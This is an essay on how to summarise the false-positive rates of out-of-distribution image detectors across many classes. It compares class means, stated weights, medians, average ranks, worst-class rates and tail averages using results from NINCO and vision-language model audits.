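
Every mean over OOD classes contains an assumption about how common the classes are. Suppose each unknown input belongs to class k with probability w_k, and these probabilities add up to 1. The chance that the detector accepts the next unknown input is then

expected FPR = Σ w_k p_k,

where p_k is the FPR of class k. If all K classes are equally likely, every w_k is 1/K and the sum is the class-mean FPR. The class mean is therefore the share of unknown inputs that would get through if every class on the list were equally common and nothing else ever turned up.

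For NINCO, that would mean that 11% of unknown inputs show one of seven dishes, at least 58% show living things, and one in 64 shows a Galápagos fur seal. No real system receives such a mixture. People who publish class means rarely claim otherwise, and most of them treat the figure as an index, like a consumer price index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket that no household buys. Much of the dispute is over whether such an index supports any conclusion beyond the classes it averages.

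The weights can also account for the harm errors cause. If accepting an input of class k causes harm c_k, the expected harm per unknown input is Σ w_k c_k p_k. Each class is weighted by the product of its frequency and harm, so a class that is ten times rarer but ten times more harmful has the same influence. An evaluator who picks a detector by its class mean assumes that this product is the same for every class.

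### The case for a single number

A single mean lets readers rank dozens of detectors quickly, and it is much more precise than the result for any one class. For the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, the standard error from sampling the images is 3.7 percentage points for the donut class and 0.5 for the mean over classes.

A prescribed mean also limits the cherry-picking that OpenOOD's fixed list of datasets was meant to prevent. A table of 64 class results doesn't do this by itself, because almost any method will beat its rivals on a few classes, and researchers can choose to write only about those.

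Another argument for averaging is that it includes difficult cases in the score. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) averaged their results over eight OOD datasets, some of which resemble the ID data. They argue that the average therefore helps to evaluate detectors on near-OOD inputs too. Their example is Birds, a dataset of bird photographs that is near-OOD for CIFAR-10.

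In their own results, a vision transformer with relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 76.0% on Birds and between 95.2% and 99.6% on each of the other seven datasets. Including Birds lowered the average from 97.8% to 95.1%, but a reader who saw only the average would hardly guess that one result was 76%. Birds is also an awkward example because "bird" is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so by the definition used for NINCO, the photographs are ID and should get high scores.

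Bitterwolf and colleagues call the class mean "a good overview" and use it to name the best detector in their study. They had few practical alternatives, because they were comparing hundreds of combinations of network and score.

### The case against

Bitterwolf and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that there may be no "true" distribution of unknown inputs to model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of autonomous driving, where engineers know that unfamiliar things will appear on the road but that they will be different each time. If there is no stable mixture of unknown inputs, there are no correct weights, and the expected FPR does not estimate anything.

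Janez Demšar raised an older, more general objection to averaging across datasets in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), a standard guide to comparing classifiers. He warned that an average is meaningless if the results on different datasets are not comparable. He also noted that one excellent result can make up for poor ones elsewhere, and one total failure can outweigh many fair results.

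The comparability problem is less serious for FPRs than for the classification accuracies Demšar had in mind. An accuracy of 60% is poor with two equally common classes but may be excellent with a thousand. An FPR of 40% always means that two in five unknown inputs passed the same threshold, whether they were fur seals or gramophones. Still, for the detectors in the NINCO study, 40% would be a great improvement on fur seals but a very poor result on gramophones.

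Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, argue that in tests of machine-learning models generally, some tasks are easier to improve on than others, even when all use the same scale. The easier tasks therefore have more influence on the average. Max-logit's advantage over MSP on NINCO fits this description, because it came mainly from the easier classes.

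The choice of classes can also change which detector has the best mean. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the scoring methods on one vision transformer, using both the older test sets and NINCO. ViM had the best mean on the older sets and Mahalanobis distance had the best on NINCO, while relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. When they kept MSP as the score and varied the network, transformers pretrained with CLIP did best on the older sets but did worse than a ConvNeXt on NINCO. Contamination in the older sets may explain some of these changes.

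### Whether any method is best everywhere

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested how consistently OOD detection methods rank across datasets. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number images, and formed 16 pairs of an ID dataset and an OOD dataset. The methods they compared included MSP, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which takes the highest class probability after softening the probabilities and slightly altering the image. No method had a better AUROC than another on all 16 pairs.

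| Comparison | Pairs won, all training data | Pairs won, 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The middle column weakens the case for averages less than the paper's title suggests. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP fairly consistently, in 14 of 16 pairs, so someone who chose it on that basis would usually have chosen well. The right-hand column is more worrying, because Mahalanobis distance and ODIN swapped order when the networks had less training data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data needed to estimate how the features vary in each direction. They conclude that there is no clear winner even after averaging over the datasets.

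They also built two artificial datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals can happen even in careful experiments. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the two ID classes. A classifier is most confident far from its boundary, so MSP scores every OOD point above every ID point and has an AUROC of 0%. A score based on the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%.

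In the other dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where the classifier is unsure, and MSP reaches 100%. The distance score reaches only 32.5%, because a few stray ID points lie very close to the OOD points. With equal weights, the average over the two datasets is 50% for MSP and 66% for the distance score. The distance score has the higher average if the first dataset gets more than about 40% of the weight, and MSP does if it gets less. An evaluator can't determine the right weight from the geometry of the points.

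Li and colleagues argue that detectors should determine whether an input belongs to a new class, but that the usual ones measure something else. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and MSP measures how confident the classifier is in the ID label it assigns. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it never had to learn what distinguishes animals from aeroplanes.

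In one experiment, they took features from classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and kept only the directions of variation that best separated the ID images from a given OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the 32 directions that helped a small vision transformer on ImageNet-OOD made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who tunes a detector to one kind of unknown input may therefore weaken it against another, and whether the mean improves depends on which OOD classes it includes.

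Some of their evidence is weaker. They report that several scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, and they treat this as a failure to notice unfamiliar inputs. But that class includes images of zebras, which a good detector should accept.

Learning theory also suggests that a result is always relative to some range of unknown inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that under broad conditions no learning method can be guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable error for every possible OOD distribution, though they identify narrower settings where such a guarantee is possible. This is a reason to state which inputs a test covers, but it doesn't show that averaging over a stated list is wrong.

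### The ID side of the comparison

The choice of which ID images to count, like the choice of OOD datasets, can reverse a ranking. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of certain gradients in the network. They used a ResNet-50 and averaged the FPR over four OOD datasets. MSP's mean FPR was 27.5 points higher than GradNorm's when all the ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points lower when only the correctly classified images counted.

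This can happen because MSP tends to give misclassified images low scores. If those images count as ID, the evaluator has to set a low threshold to accept 95% of the ID images, and many OOD images get through. Leaving out the misclassified images allows a higher threshold. Zhu and colleagues prefer to leave them out because a safe system should reject images that it would misclassify. Their point applies equally to class-by-class results, which use the same threshold, so it is a reason to state which images count as ID rather than to give up the mean.

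### Seven foods and an eleven-point lead

NINCO's class results let readers test how much the weights matter. On the vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance leads ReAct with energy by 11 points over all 64 classes. Someone building a food-recognition system might care only about the seven classes from a food dataset.

| OOD class | Mahalanobis | ReAct with energy | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken quesadillas | 73.0% | 88.0% | 95.0% |
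| Crème brûlée | 14.1% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| Cupcakes | 35.0% | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Donuts | 84.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| French fries | 3.0% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 68.7% | 22.4% | 47.8% |
| Waffles | 59.0% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| **Mean of the seven foods** | **48.1%** | **47.2%** | **57.4%** |
| **Mean of all 64 classes** | **27.5%** | **38.5%** | **37.8%** |

The lead disappears on food, where ReAct with energy is 0.9 points ahead. That is less than the standard error of either mean (about 1.7 points), so the two are effectively tied, and ViM, at 47.3%, ties with them.

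The tie depends heavily on spaghetti. Without it, Mahalanobis distance would have the lower mean false-positive rate, at 44.7% against 51.3% for ReAct with energy. Mahalanobis distance accepted 46 of the 67 spaghetti pictures and ReAct with energy accepted 15. That difference is too large to be a fluke of sampling, so the tie's dependence on spaghetti is not a good reason to distrust the food mean. A system that often sees spaghetti should use ReAct with energy, regardless of either mean.

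Max-logit did worse than ReAct with energy on all seven foods, so it ranks lower however the foods are weighted. Small differences, such as the one for waffles, could still be due to chance.

Differences in how much harm each error does can reverse the choice of detector, as differences in class frequency can. Suppose the only unknown inputs are cupcakes and spaghetti, in equal numbers. ReAct with energy accepts 39% of them and Mahalanobis distance accepts 52%. But if accepting a cupcake does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as accepting a plate of spaghetti, Mahalanobis distance does less harm on average.

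### Replacing the mean with another summary

An evaluator who thinks the mean is the problem might try a different formula. The next table applies several formulas to the same seven foods. The pooled rates use image counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary of the seven foods | Mahalanobis | ReAct with energy | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 48.1% | 47.2% | ReAct, narrowly |
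| Pooled rate | 46.8% | 47.9% | Mahalanobis, narrowly |
| Median | 59.0% | 52.5% | ReAct |
| Geometric mean | 32.3% | 35.9% | Mahalanobis |
| Average rank of these two | 1.43 | 1.57 | Mahalanobis |
| Average rank with max-logit added | 1.86 | 1.57 | ReAct |

The **median** resists outliers, but here it ignores most of the evidence. Waffles are the middle class for both detectors, so the 6.5-point difference between the medians comes from 61 waffle pictures, of which Mahalanobis distance accepted 36 and ReAct with energy accepted 32.

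Across all 64 classes, Mahalanobis distance has a median false-positive rate of 14.8%, clearly better than the other method's median of about 27%. Its median would stay at 14.8% even if it accepted every image in its 31 hardest classes, but its mean would rise to about 51%. Because the median can miss failures on nearly half the classes, it is a poor substitute for the mean when evaluating a safety filter.

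The **geometric mean** multiplies the K rates and takes the Kth root. It treats a fall from 2% to 1% as equal to a fall from 100% to 50%. Almost all of Mahalanobis distance's advantage on this measure comes from French fries, where it accepted three pictures in 100 and ReAct with energy accepted six. On the full list, the geometric mean can't compare the two detectors, because each accepted no images in several classes and a single zero makes the product zero.

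Adding a small constant to every rate avoids the zeros, but the size of the constant is another arbitrary choice, and it can change which detector appears better. Suppose detector A has FPRs of 1% and 90% on two classes, and detector B has 10% and 20%. If the evaluator adds one percentage point to each rate before taking the geometric mean and subtracts it afterwards, A scores 12.5% and B scores 14.2%, so A appears better. With five points, B appears better, scoring 14.4% to A's 18.9%.

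The **average rank** avoids the problem of comparability because it uses only the order of the detectors on each class. It therefore treats the 3-point difference on French fries and the 46-point difference on spaghetti alike. Adding a third detector can also reverse the order of the first two, as the last two rows of the table show. Between the two detectors alone, Mahalanobis distance has the better average rank because it wins on four of the seven foods. Adding max-logit puts ReAct with energy ahead, although the results for both detectors are unchanged. Mahalanobis distance drops from second place to third on donuts, spaghetti and waffles, while max-logit never finishes ahead of ReAct with energy.

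### Why rankings of rankings are unstable

This reversal is an instance of a general result about voting. Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, which lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Consider any rule that combines the tasks' rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. Arrow's theorem implies that the rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

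- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every task ranks model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the outcome.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B.

Average ranks violate the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models tie, and adding another model breaks the tie even though each task still orders the original models the same way. They also found that adding weaker models to one part of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, changed the order of the models in the top fifth.

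*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) takes HELM results for MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects, and averages each model's ranks for accuracy, response time and answer length. On 44 of the subjects, adding a particular model could reverse the order of two others. In one case, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5.

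A majority vote between each pair of detectors avoids this problem. Mahalanobis distance beats ReAct with energy on the foods by four votes to three, no matter which other detectors are compared. But majority votes can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found such a cycle on 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched sets of three metrics.

They also describe conditions that rule circles out. One is that the models can be placed in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. This condition held on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics in their test. An evaluator could run the same check with OOD classes in place of metrics, since the mathematics is the same, but a varied list of classes may not pass.

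Irrelevant changes can also affect rankings based on average scores, according to Zhang and Hardt. They measured the diversity and sensitivity of 18 existing benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should not affect it. They added weaker models to the rank-based benchmarks and gave some test items random labels in the score-based ones. Random labels bring the models' scores on a task closer together without favouring any of them.

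The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. None offered a better compromise between diversity and sensitivity than linear interpolation between a benchmark that repeats one task and a benchmark of random rankings. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini) likewise reports that model rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects and that comparisons must account for this.

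None of the 18 benchmarks tests OOD detectors, so the trade-off applies to NINCO only by analogy. Still, contamination can act like random labels by bringing the detectors' measured FPRs for a class closer together. The variety that makes NINCO's class results informative also makes an overall ranking easier to change. An evaluator could get a stable ranking by testing only on similar classes, such as species of cuttlefish, but the ranking would apply only to those classes.

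*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) repeats a warning from research on optimization software that the chosen algorithm will always depend on the method used to combine the rankings. In the food example, this holds when two detectors are close, but the formula matters less when one detector leads on many classes. Across all 64 classes, Mahalanobis distance has a lower mean and median FPR than ReAct with energy, and it has the lower FPR on more than 40 of them.

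### Stating the weights

Since every mean has weights, an evaluator can choose them openly. For a system already in use, the evaluator can label a random sample of incoming images and estimate how often each kind of unknown input occurs. The sample has to include images that the detector accepted as well as those it rejected, or the classes it wrongly accepts will seem rarer than they are. The weighted mean then estimates the share of unknown inputs that the detector will accept, as long as the mixture of classes stays the same.

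Often the evaluator has no such data. Invented weights are no more accurate than equal ones, and they give an author who already has results another way to favour a preferred detector. A more useful calculation is to find the weights at which the conclusion changes. Suppose detector A leads by d₁ points on most classes and detector B leads by d₂ points on a particular group. B has the better weighted mean only if the group's share of unknown inputs exceeds

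d₁ / (d₁ + d₂).

Mahalanobis distance leads ReAct with energy by 12.5 points on the 57 NINCO classes outside the food group and trails by 0.9 points on food. Food would therefore have to make up more than 93% of unknown inputs before ReAct with energy became the better choice. Spaghetti alone would have to make up only about 20%, because ReAct with energy has such a large lead on that class. A canteen operator can judge whether 20% is realistic much more easily than they could estimate a probability for each of the 64 classes. The calculation assumes that classes within each group are equally common, so an evaluator should repeat it for any group whose members differ a lot.

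Publishing a mean for each group is a simpler remedy. With Mahalanobis distance, the means are 48% for food and 25% for everything else; with ReAct with energy, they are 47% and 37%. These four numbers are enough to show that the 11-point lead does not extend to food. Group means still hide differences within a group, such as the one between French fries and spaghetti, and someone has to decide which classes belong in each group. NINCO's glasses of milk came from a different source than the seven foods, but an evaluator could reasonably include them. The food means would then be 52.4% and 49.9%, and ReAct with energy would lead by 2.5 points instead of 0.9. As with the failure limit for unit tests, the evaluator should fix the groups in advance.

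### What each side concedes

People who rely on means generally accept that a mean is incomplete. Azizmalayeri and colleagues put averages in their main table and the results for every dataset in an appendix, and used the latter to argue that their method's advantage did not depend on the averaging. Bitterwolf and colleagues admit that a single number "cannot tell the full story".

The critics still use aggregates themselves. Tajwar and colleagues count wins over 16 pairs of datasets, which gives every pair the same weight and ignores the size of each win. Li and colleagues support their case against the usual detectors by reporting that logit-based scores have an average FPR of over 60% across 14 networks. Neither group could have described its results briefly without such a figure. Tajwar and colleagues propose studying narrower problems on which methods behave consistently, and a mean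 would be much less controversial within a narrow enough problem.

The remaining disagreement is about claims of general superiority. Even a strict critic can accept that Mahalanobis distance has a class-mean FPR of 27.5% on NINCO's 64 classes, equally weighted, because this claim covers only a known list of classes. Calling Mahalanobis distance the best OOD detector requires either class weights that somebody can defend or a lead that holds under any plausible weights. The NINCO results provide neither for a system that mostly receives images of food.

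## Reporting the worst classes and the tail

An evaluator who cannot defend any set of class weights can report how the detector does on its hardest classes. The simplest such figure is the **worst-class FPR**, the highest FPR among the K classes tested:

worst-class FPR = max p_k.

A **high quantile** ignores a stated share of the hardest classes and gives the highest rate among the rest. If F(x) is the share of classes with an FPR of x or less, as in the cumulative plot, then

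Q(β) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ β.

With β = 0.9, at least 90% of the classes have an FPR no higher than Q. The **tail average** is the mean FPR of the m hardest classes:

T(m) = (p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ₘ₎) / m,

where p₍₁₎ is the highest rate, p₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. People who measure financial risk call the quantile "value at risk" and the tail average "conditional value at risk", and papers on machine learning often use those names.

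For the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, the six NINCO classes with the highest false-positive rates (FPR) are fur seals (97.8%), cat-faced spiders (91.0%), donuts (84.0%), glasses of milk and marbled newts (82.0% each) and high heels (79.8%). The worst-class FPR is 97.8%, and the worst six average 86.1%. The 90th percentile is 79.0%, the rate for Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo, which is 58th of the 64 classes in ascending order. All three figures are far above the class mean of 27.5%. Six classes are 9.4% of the list. An exact worst tenth would be 6.4 classes, which would include the tree-kangaroo with a weight of 0.4 and lower the average to 85.7%.

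The 90th percentile has the same weakness as the median. It would still be 79.0% if the detector accepted every image in the six harder classes. The tail average includes those classes. On the cumulative plot, it is the area above the curve within the top strip, divided by the strip's height.

The same figures for six scoring methods on this network, calculated from the class rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues published, are as follows.

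| Scoring method | Class mean | 90th percentile | Worst six | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.5% | 79.0% | 86.1% | 97.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 31.2% | 83.0% | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 77.4% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Max-logit | 37.8% | 88.0% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| ReAct with energy | 38.5% | 93.0% | 96.2% | 100% |
| MSP | 51.9% | 90.0% | 95.6% | 100% |

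Mahalanobis distance has the lowest mean FPR, but ViM has the lowest worst-class FPR. That second difference is weak evidence, since it compares 89 of 91 fur seals for Mahalanobis distance with 93 of 100 tree-kangaroos for ViM. Their tail averages are 0.6 points apart, with a standard error of about 1.4 points each, so the two methods are tied on their hardest classes, and ViM's higher mean comes from the other classes.

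The worst-class FPR varies by only 7 points across these methods, while the mean FPR varies by 24, so the worst-class figure is little help in choosing between them. It does show that every method accepts nearly all the images in at least one class.

### When unknown inputs concentrate on a weak point

The class mean weights every unknown class equally, but most unknown inputs may come from one class. A wildlife camera on a Galápagos beach would photograph many fur seals, and this detector would accept about 98% of them. Someone trying to get an unknown input past the detector can also test several kinds of object and use one that it accepts.

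The worst-class FPR covers both situations, because it is the highest expected FPR that any mixture of the tested classes can produce. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst class has all the weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to train classifiers for their worst group of inputs instead of the average.

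One of their test sets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way classified 97.3% of all test images correctly, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy was 94.8% overall and 41.1% in the worst group.

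Training on the worst group's error did not help much at first, because the networks had learned the training images almost perfectly in every group and there was little error left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on the celebrity photographs, while average accuracy fell to 93.2% and 91.8%.

They also found that the average can hide a change for the worse. When they trained a Waterbirds network in the usual way with a strong penalty on large weights, its average accuracy was still 95.7%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 21.3%. An evaluator who checked only the retrained model's average would probably have approved it.

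Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is easier to interpret than worst-class FPR on NINCO. Every Waterbirds test image shows one of two kinds of bird on one of two backgrounds, so accuracy on any mixture of these four groups is at least as high as on the worst one. NINCO's 64 classes are a small selection of the things a camera could photograph, so a class outside the list could have a higher FPR than any on it.

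### Choosing how much of the tail to average

Planning for every possible mixture can be too cautious. Sagawa and colleagues warn that allowing for a very broad set of mixtures can produce models built for implausible cases. For example, a system that receives only fur seals is implausible almost everywhere outside the Galápagos.

The tail average offers a compromise. Suppose we don't know the class weights but are willing to assume that no class makes up more than a sixth of the unknown inputs. The least favorable mixture then consists of the six hardest classes in equal shares, and its expected FPR is their average, 86.1%. The same reasoning works for any limit of the form 1/m. For the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, it gives these results:

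| Largest share any one class can have | Classes averaged | Highest possible expected FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 97.8% |
| 50% | 2 | 94.4% |
| 16.7% | 6 | 86.1% |
| 6.25% | 16 | 72.9% |
| 3.1% | 32 | 50.9% |
| 1.6% | 64 | 27.5% |

The last row is the class mean, because a limit of 1/64 leaves only one possible mixture. An evaluator can therefore choose the size of the tail before looking at the results, based on how large a share of the unknown inputs a single kind could make up. All of these figures assume that the unknown inputs belong to the listed classes.

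### How the list of classes affects the maximum

Adding a class to a test can raise or lower the mean FPR, but it can never lower the worst-class FPR. A detector tested on 600 classes will therefore tend to have a higher worst-class FPR than the same detector tested on 60 classes of the same kind, so the more thorough test makes it look worse. This is why worst-class FPRs from different class lists are not comparable, even if both lists are clean.

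Removing a class can be just as misleading, because a researcher who wants a lower maximum has to justify dropping only one. Without the fur seals, the worst-class FPR for Mahalanobis distance would fall from 97.8% to 91.0%. The average of the worst six would fall by about 3 points, to 83.0%, and the class mean by about 1 point.

Readers may also disagree about whether that class belongs on the list. Fur seals and sea lions are both eared seals, and a user who doesn't mind a fur seal being called a sea lion could reasonably ignore the result. The same goes for cat-faced spiders and barn spiders. Without the seals and the spiders, the worst class would be donuts, at 84%.

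A mislabelled class is a more serious problem. The "underwater" class of Places contains ID objects such as coral reefs and scuba divers, so even a perfect detector would have a very high worst-class FPR. One bad class among 64 can change the mean by at most 1.6 points, but it can determine the maximum alone. Before publishing a maximum, an evaluator should check at least the worst five or six classes for ID objects.

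### Why the highest of several noisy rates is too high

The highest observed rate tends to overstate the highest true rate because the evaluator picks it partly for its luck. Suppose a detector has a true FPR of exactly 80% on each of ten classes, and each class has 100 images. The standard error of each observed rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points.

The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected maximum is therefore about 80 + 1.54 × 4 = 86%, and an exact binomial calculation also gives 86%. The worst-class FPR is thus 6 points too high on average, even when the evaluation contains no mistakes.

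The error shrinks as the number of images per class grows. With 20 images per class, the expected maximum would be about 93%, and with 400 it would be about 83%. Averaging the worst few classes reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With 100 images per class, the worst three of the ten classes would average about 84%.

Small classes are more likely to reach the top of the list by chance. On the vision transformer, MSP's six hardest classes include the cyanobacterium *M. wesenbergii*, with 33 images, and the horse hoof clam, with 31. MSP accepted 29 of the clam images, a rate with a 95% interval of 79% to 98%. The clam may well be one of MSP's hardest classes, but 31 images are too few to determine its rank.

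An evaluator with enough images can avoid this error by ranking the classes on some images and measuring them on others, as Galil and colleagues did. In the example with ten equal classes, the class ranked worst would average 80% on the second set of images. When the classes differ, the class ranked worst on the first set may not be the true worst, so this method tends to understate the true maximum slightly.

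The bias is probably small for the fur seals. Their rate is well above the second-highest rate, for cat-faced spiders, and so close to 100% that luck could not have raised it much. The correction matters most when many classes have similarly high rates or when the classes are small.

### Worst cases across seventeen ID datasets

A report can also give the worst case across the tasks a detector might be used for. De la Jara and colleagues kept the scoring methods fixed and changed the ID data to test whether a detector that performs best on ImageNet also does well on other ID datasets. Their figures describe the spread over ID datasets, not over OOD classes. Each figure is an average over several sources of OOD images, so it can hide a class on which the detector fails.

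They tested vision-language models, which have learned to match images with text. Such a model can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the name of each ID class. The main audit used CLIP, 17 ID datasets and seven detectors. Besides MSP, max-logit, energy and Mahalanobis distance, it included three methods designed for these models:

- **MCM** applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the class names and takes the largest result.
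- **GL-MCM** does the same but also looks at separate patches of the image.
- **NegLabel** also compares the image with about 10,000 words from WordNet that are not ID classes.

De la Jara and colleagues leave one textures dataset out of their summary because its OOD images include textures from the same source. The mean and worst columns below are theirs, and the average of the worst four was calculated from their table.

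| Detector | Mean of 16 | Worst four | Worst | ID dataset with the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 87.8% | 96% | ImageNet-1K |
| NegLabel | 36.5% | 64.5% | 89% | CIFAR-100 |
| Max-logit | 51.3% | 98.3% | 100% | Infographics |
| GL-MCM | 52.4% | 88.3% | 96% | Quick line drawings |
| MCM | 55.8% | 93.3% | 98% | Satellite images |
| MSP | 63.7% | 93.5% | 98% | Satellite images |
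| Energy | 68.1% | 99.5% | 100% | Clip art and infographics |

Every detector has an FPR above 80% on at least one dataset. Mahalanobis distance has the lowest mean FPR, but NegLabel has the lowest maximum. Their means differ by only 1.6 points and their maximums by 7, but their tail averages, taken over each detector's worst four datasets, differ by 23. Mahalanobis distance is above 80% on four datasets: ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-200, paintings and infographics. NegLabel is above 50% on only two, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits). The tail average shows this difference much better than the maximum does.

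The worst case matters to someone choosing a detector before knowing what task it will be used for. A team that already has a task should look at the row for that task. On photographs of 200 bird species, Mahalanobis distance, max-logit and NegLabel all have an FPR of 2%, so a team building a bird classifier can ignore max-logit's 100% FPR on infographics.

Some of the high rates may also reflect the test data. De la Jara and colleagues compared most ID datasets with a shared pool of OOD images and did not remove images whose subjects overlap with the ID classes. They describe those comparisons as stress tests rather than strict tests of novelty. If the ID data are paintings of everyday objects and the OOD pool contains photographs of similar objects, the application determines whether a detector should reject the photographs.

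### Why the failures move from one dataset to another

De la Jara and colleagues explain most of the reversals with two properties of an image's similarity scores. Level is how strongly the image matches its best class name, and sharpness is how far that match stands above the average for all the class names. Max-logit uses level, while MCM uses only sharpness because the softmax discards the level.

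On the bird photographs, level separates ID from OOD images almost perfectly, and max-logit has an FPR of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. On ImageNet-1K, sharpness is more useful, and MCM has the lower FPR, at 61% compared with 75% for max-logit. Satellite images don't match any of their class names sharply, so MCM does no better than guessing on them.

A second study used 18 ID datasets, five of the detectors and two more vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. It groups the results into 13 units, counting six datasets of different drawing and photograph styles as one. Changing only the vision-language model changed which detector was best in seven of the 13 units. It could also make a detector fail where it had not failed before. With handwritten digits as the ID data, MCM had an FPR of 32% on CLIP and 38% on PE-Core, but 89% on SigLIP2.

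The mean was no more stable, since two ways of calculating it put different detectors first. When De la Jara and colleagues weighted ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST equally, GL-MCM had the lowest mean of the five detectors, at 38.1% against 40.2% for max-logit. With equal weight on the 13 units, max-logit had the lowest, at 41.3% against 44.8% for GL-MCM. Part of the reason for the change is that the two calculations cover different datasets.

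The proposed remedy is a guard that can be added to any of these detectors. It converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles of the ID data and uses the lowest, so an image must look normal in all three respects to be accepted. On CLIP, the guard cut MCM's FPR on satellite images from 99.6% to 65.0%. With the guard, MCM's worst unit was the group of drawings and other styles, where the FPR fell only from 90.3% to 85.1%.

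The guard also shows that the mean can improve while the tail gets worse. Over 135 combinations of detector, model and task, the full guard lowered the average FPR by 5.7 points but raised it in 55 of the combinations, one of them by 16 points. A weaker version, which keeps two-thirds of the weight on the original score, lowered the average by only 1.5 points, but raised the FPR of any one combination by at most 1.0 point. De la Jara and colleagues chose that weight after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent, so it still needs to be tested on new data. They recommend reporting the worst ID dataset and repeating the evaluation whenever the ID data or the model changes.

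### Putting a statistical limit on the tail

Statistics can extend results from the tested classes to untested ones under one strong assumption. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) provides upper limits for the mean, a quantile and a tail average of a model's losses, which are numerical scores for how bad each error is. The limits need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they do require tested and future cases to be independent draws from the same distribution.

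For a quantile, the method can be as simple as counting. Suppose someone had drawn NINCO's 64 classes at random from a large catalogue, and we want an upper limit for the 90th percentile of the whole catalogue. Each class then has a 10% chance of coming from the hardest tenth. The chance that at least three of the 64 do so is

1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) = 1 − 0.001 − 0.008 − 0.029 ≈ 0.96.

If at least three of the sampled classes have rates at or above the catalogue's 90th percentile, the third-highest rate in the sample does too. With Mahalanobis distance, the third-highest rate is 84.0%, for donuts. We could then say with 96% confidence that at least nine-tenths of the classes in the catalogue have an FPR of 84% or less. The observed 90th percentile is 79%, about 5 points lower.

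No method based on a random sample of classes can give a useful limit on the false-positive rate of the worst class in the catalogue. With 64 random classes, the most we can say with 95% confidence is that at least 95.4% of the catalogue's classes have a rate no higher than the highest in the sample, because 0.954⁶⁴ is about 0.05. The other classes, up to 4.6% of the catalogue, could have any false-positive rate.

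This uncertainty makes it hard to put a useful upper bound on the tail average. Snell and colleagues first find a curve that lies below the true cumulative curve with high confidence, then assume the highest possible loss in any part of the tail where the sample can't rule it out. The usual way to find such a curve allows the same error at every height. With 64 classes and 95% confidence, that error is about 15 percentage points. The worst 15% of classes could then all have an FPR of 100%, so the upper bound on the average for the worst tenth is a useless 100%.

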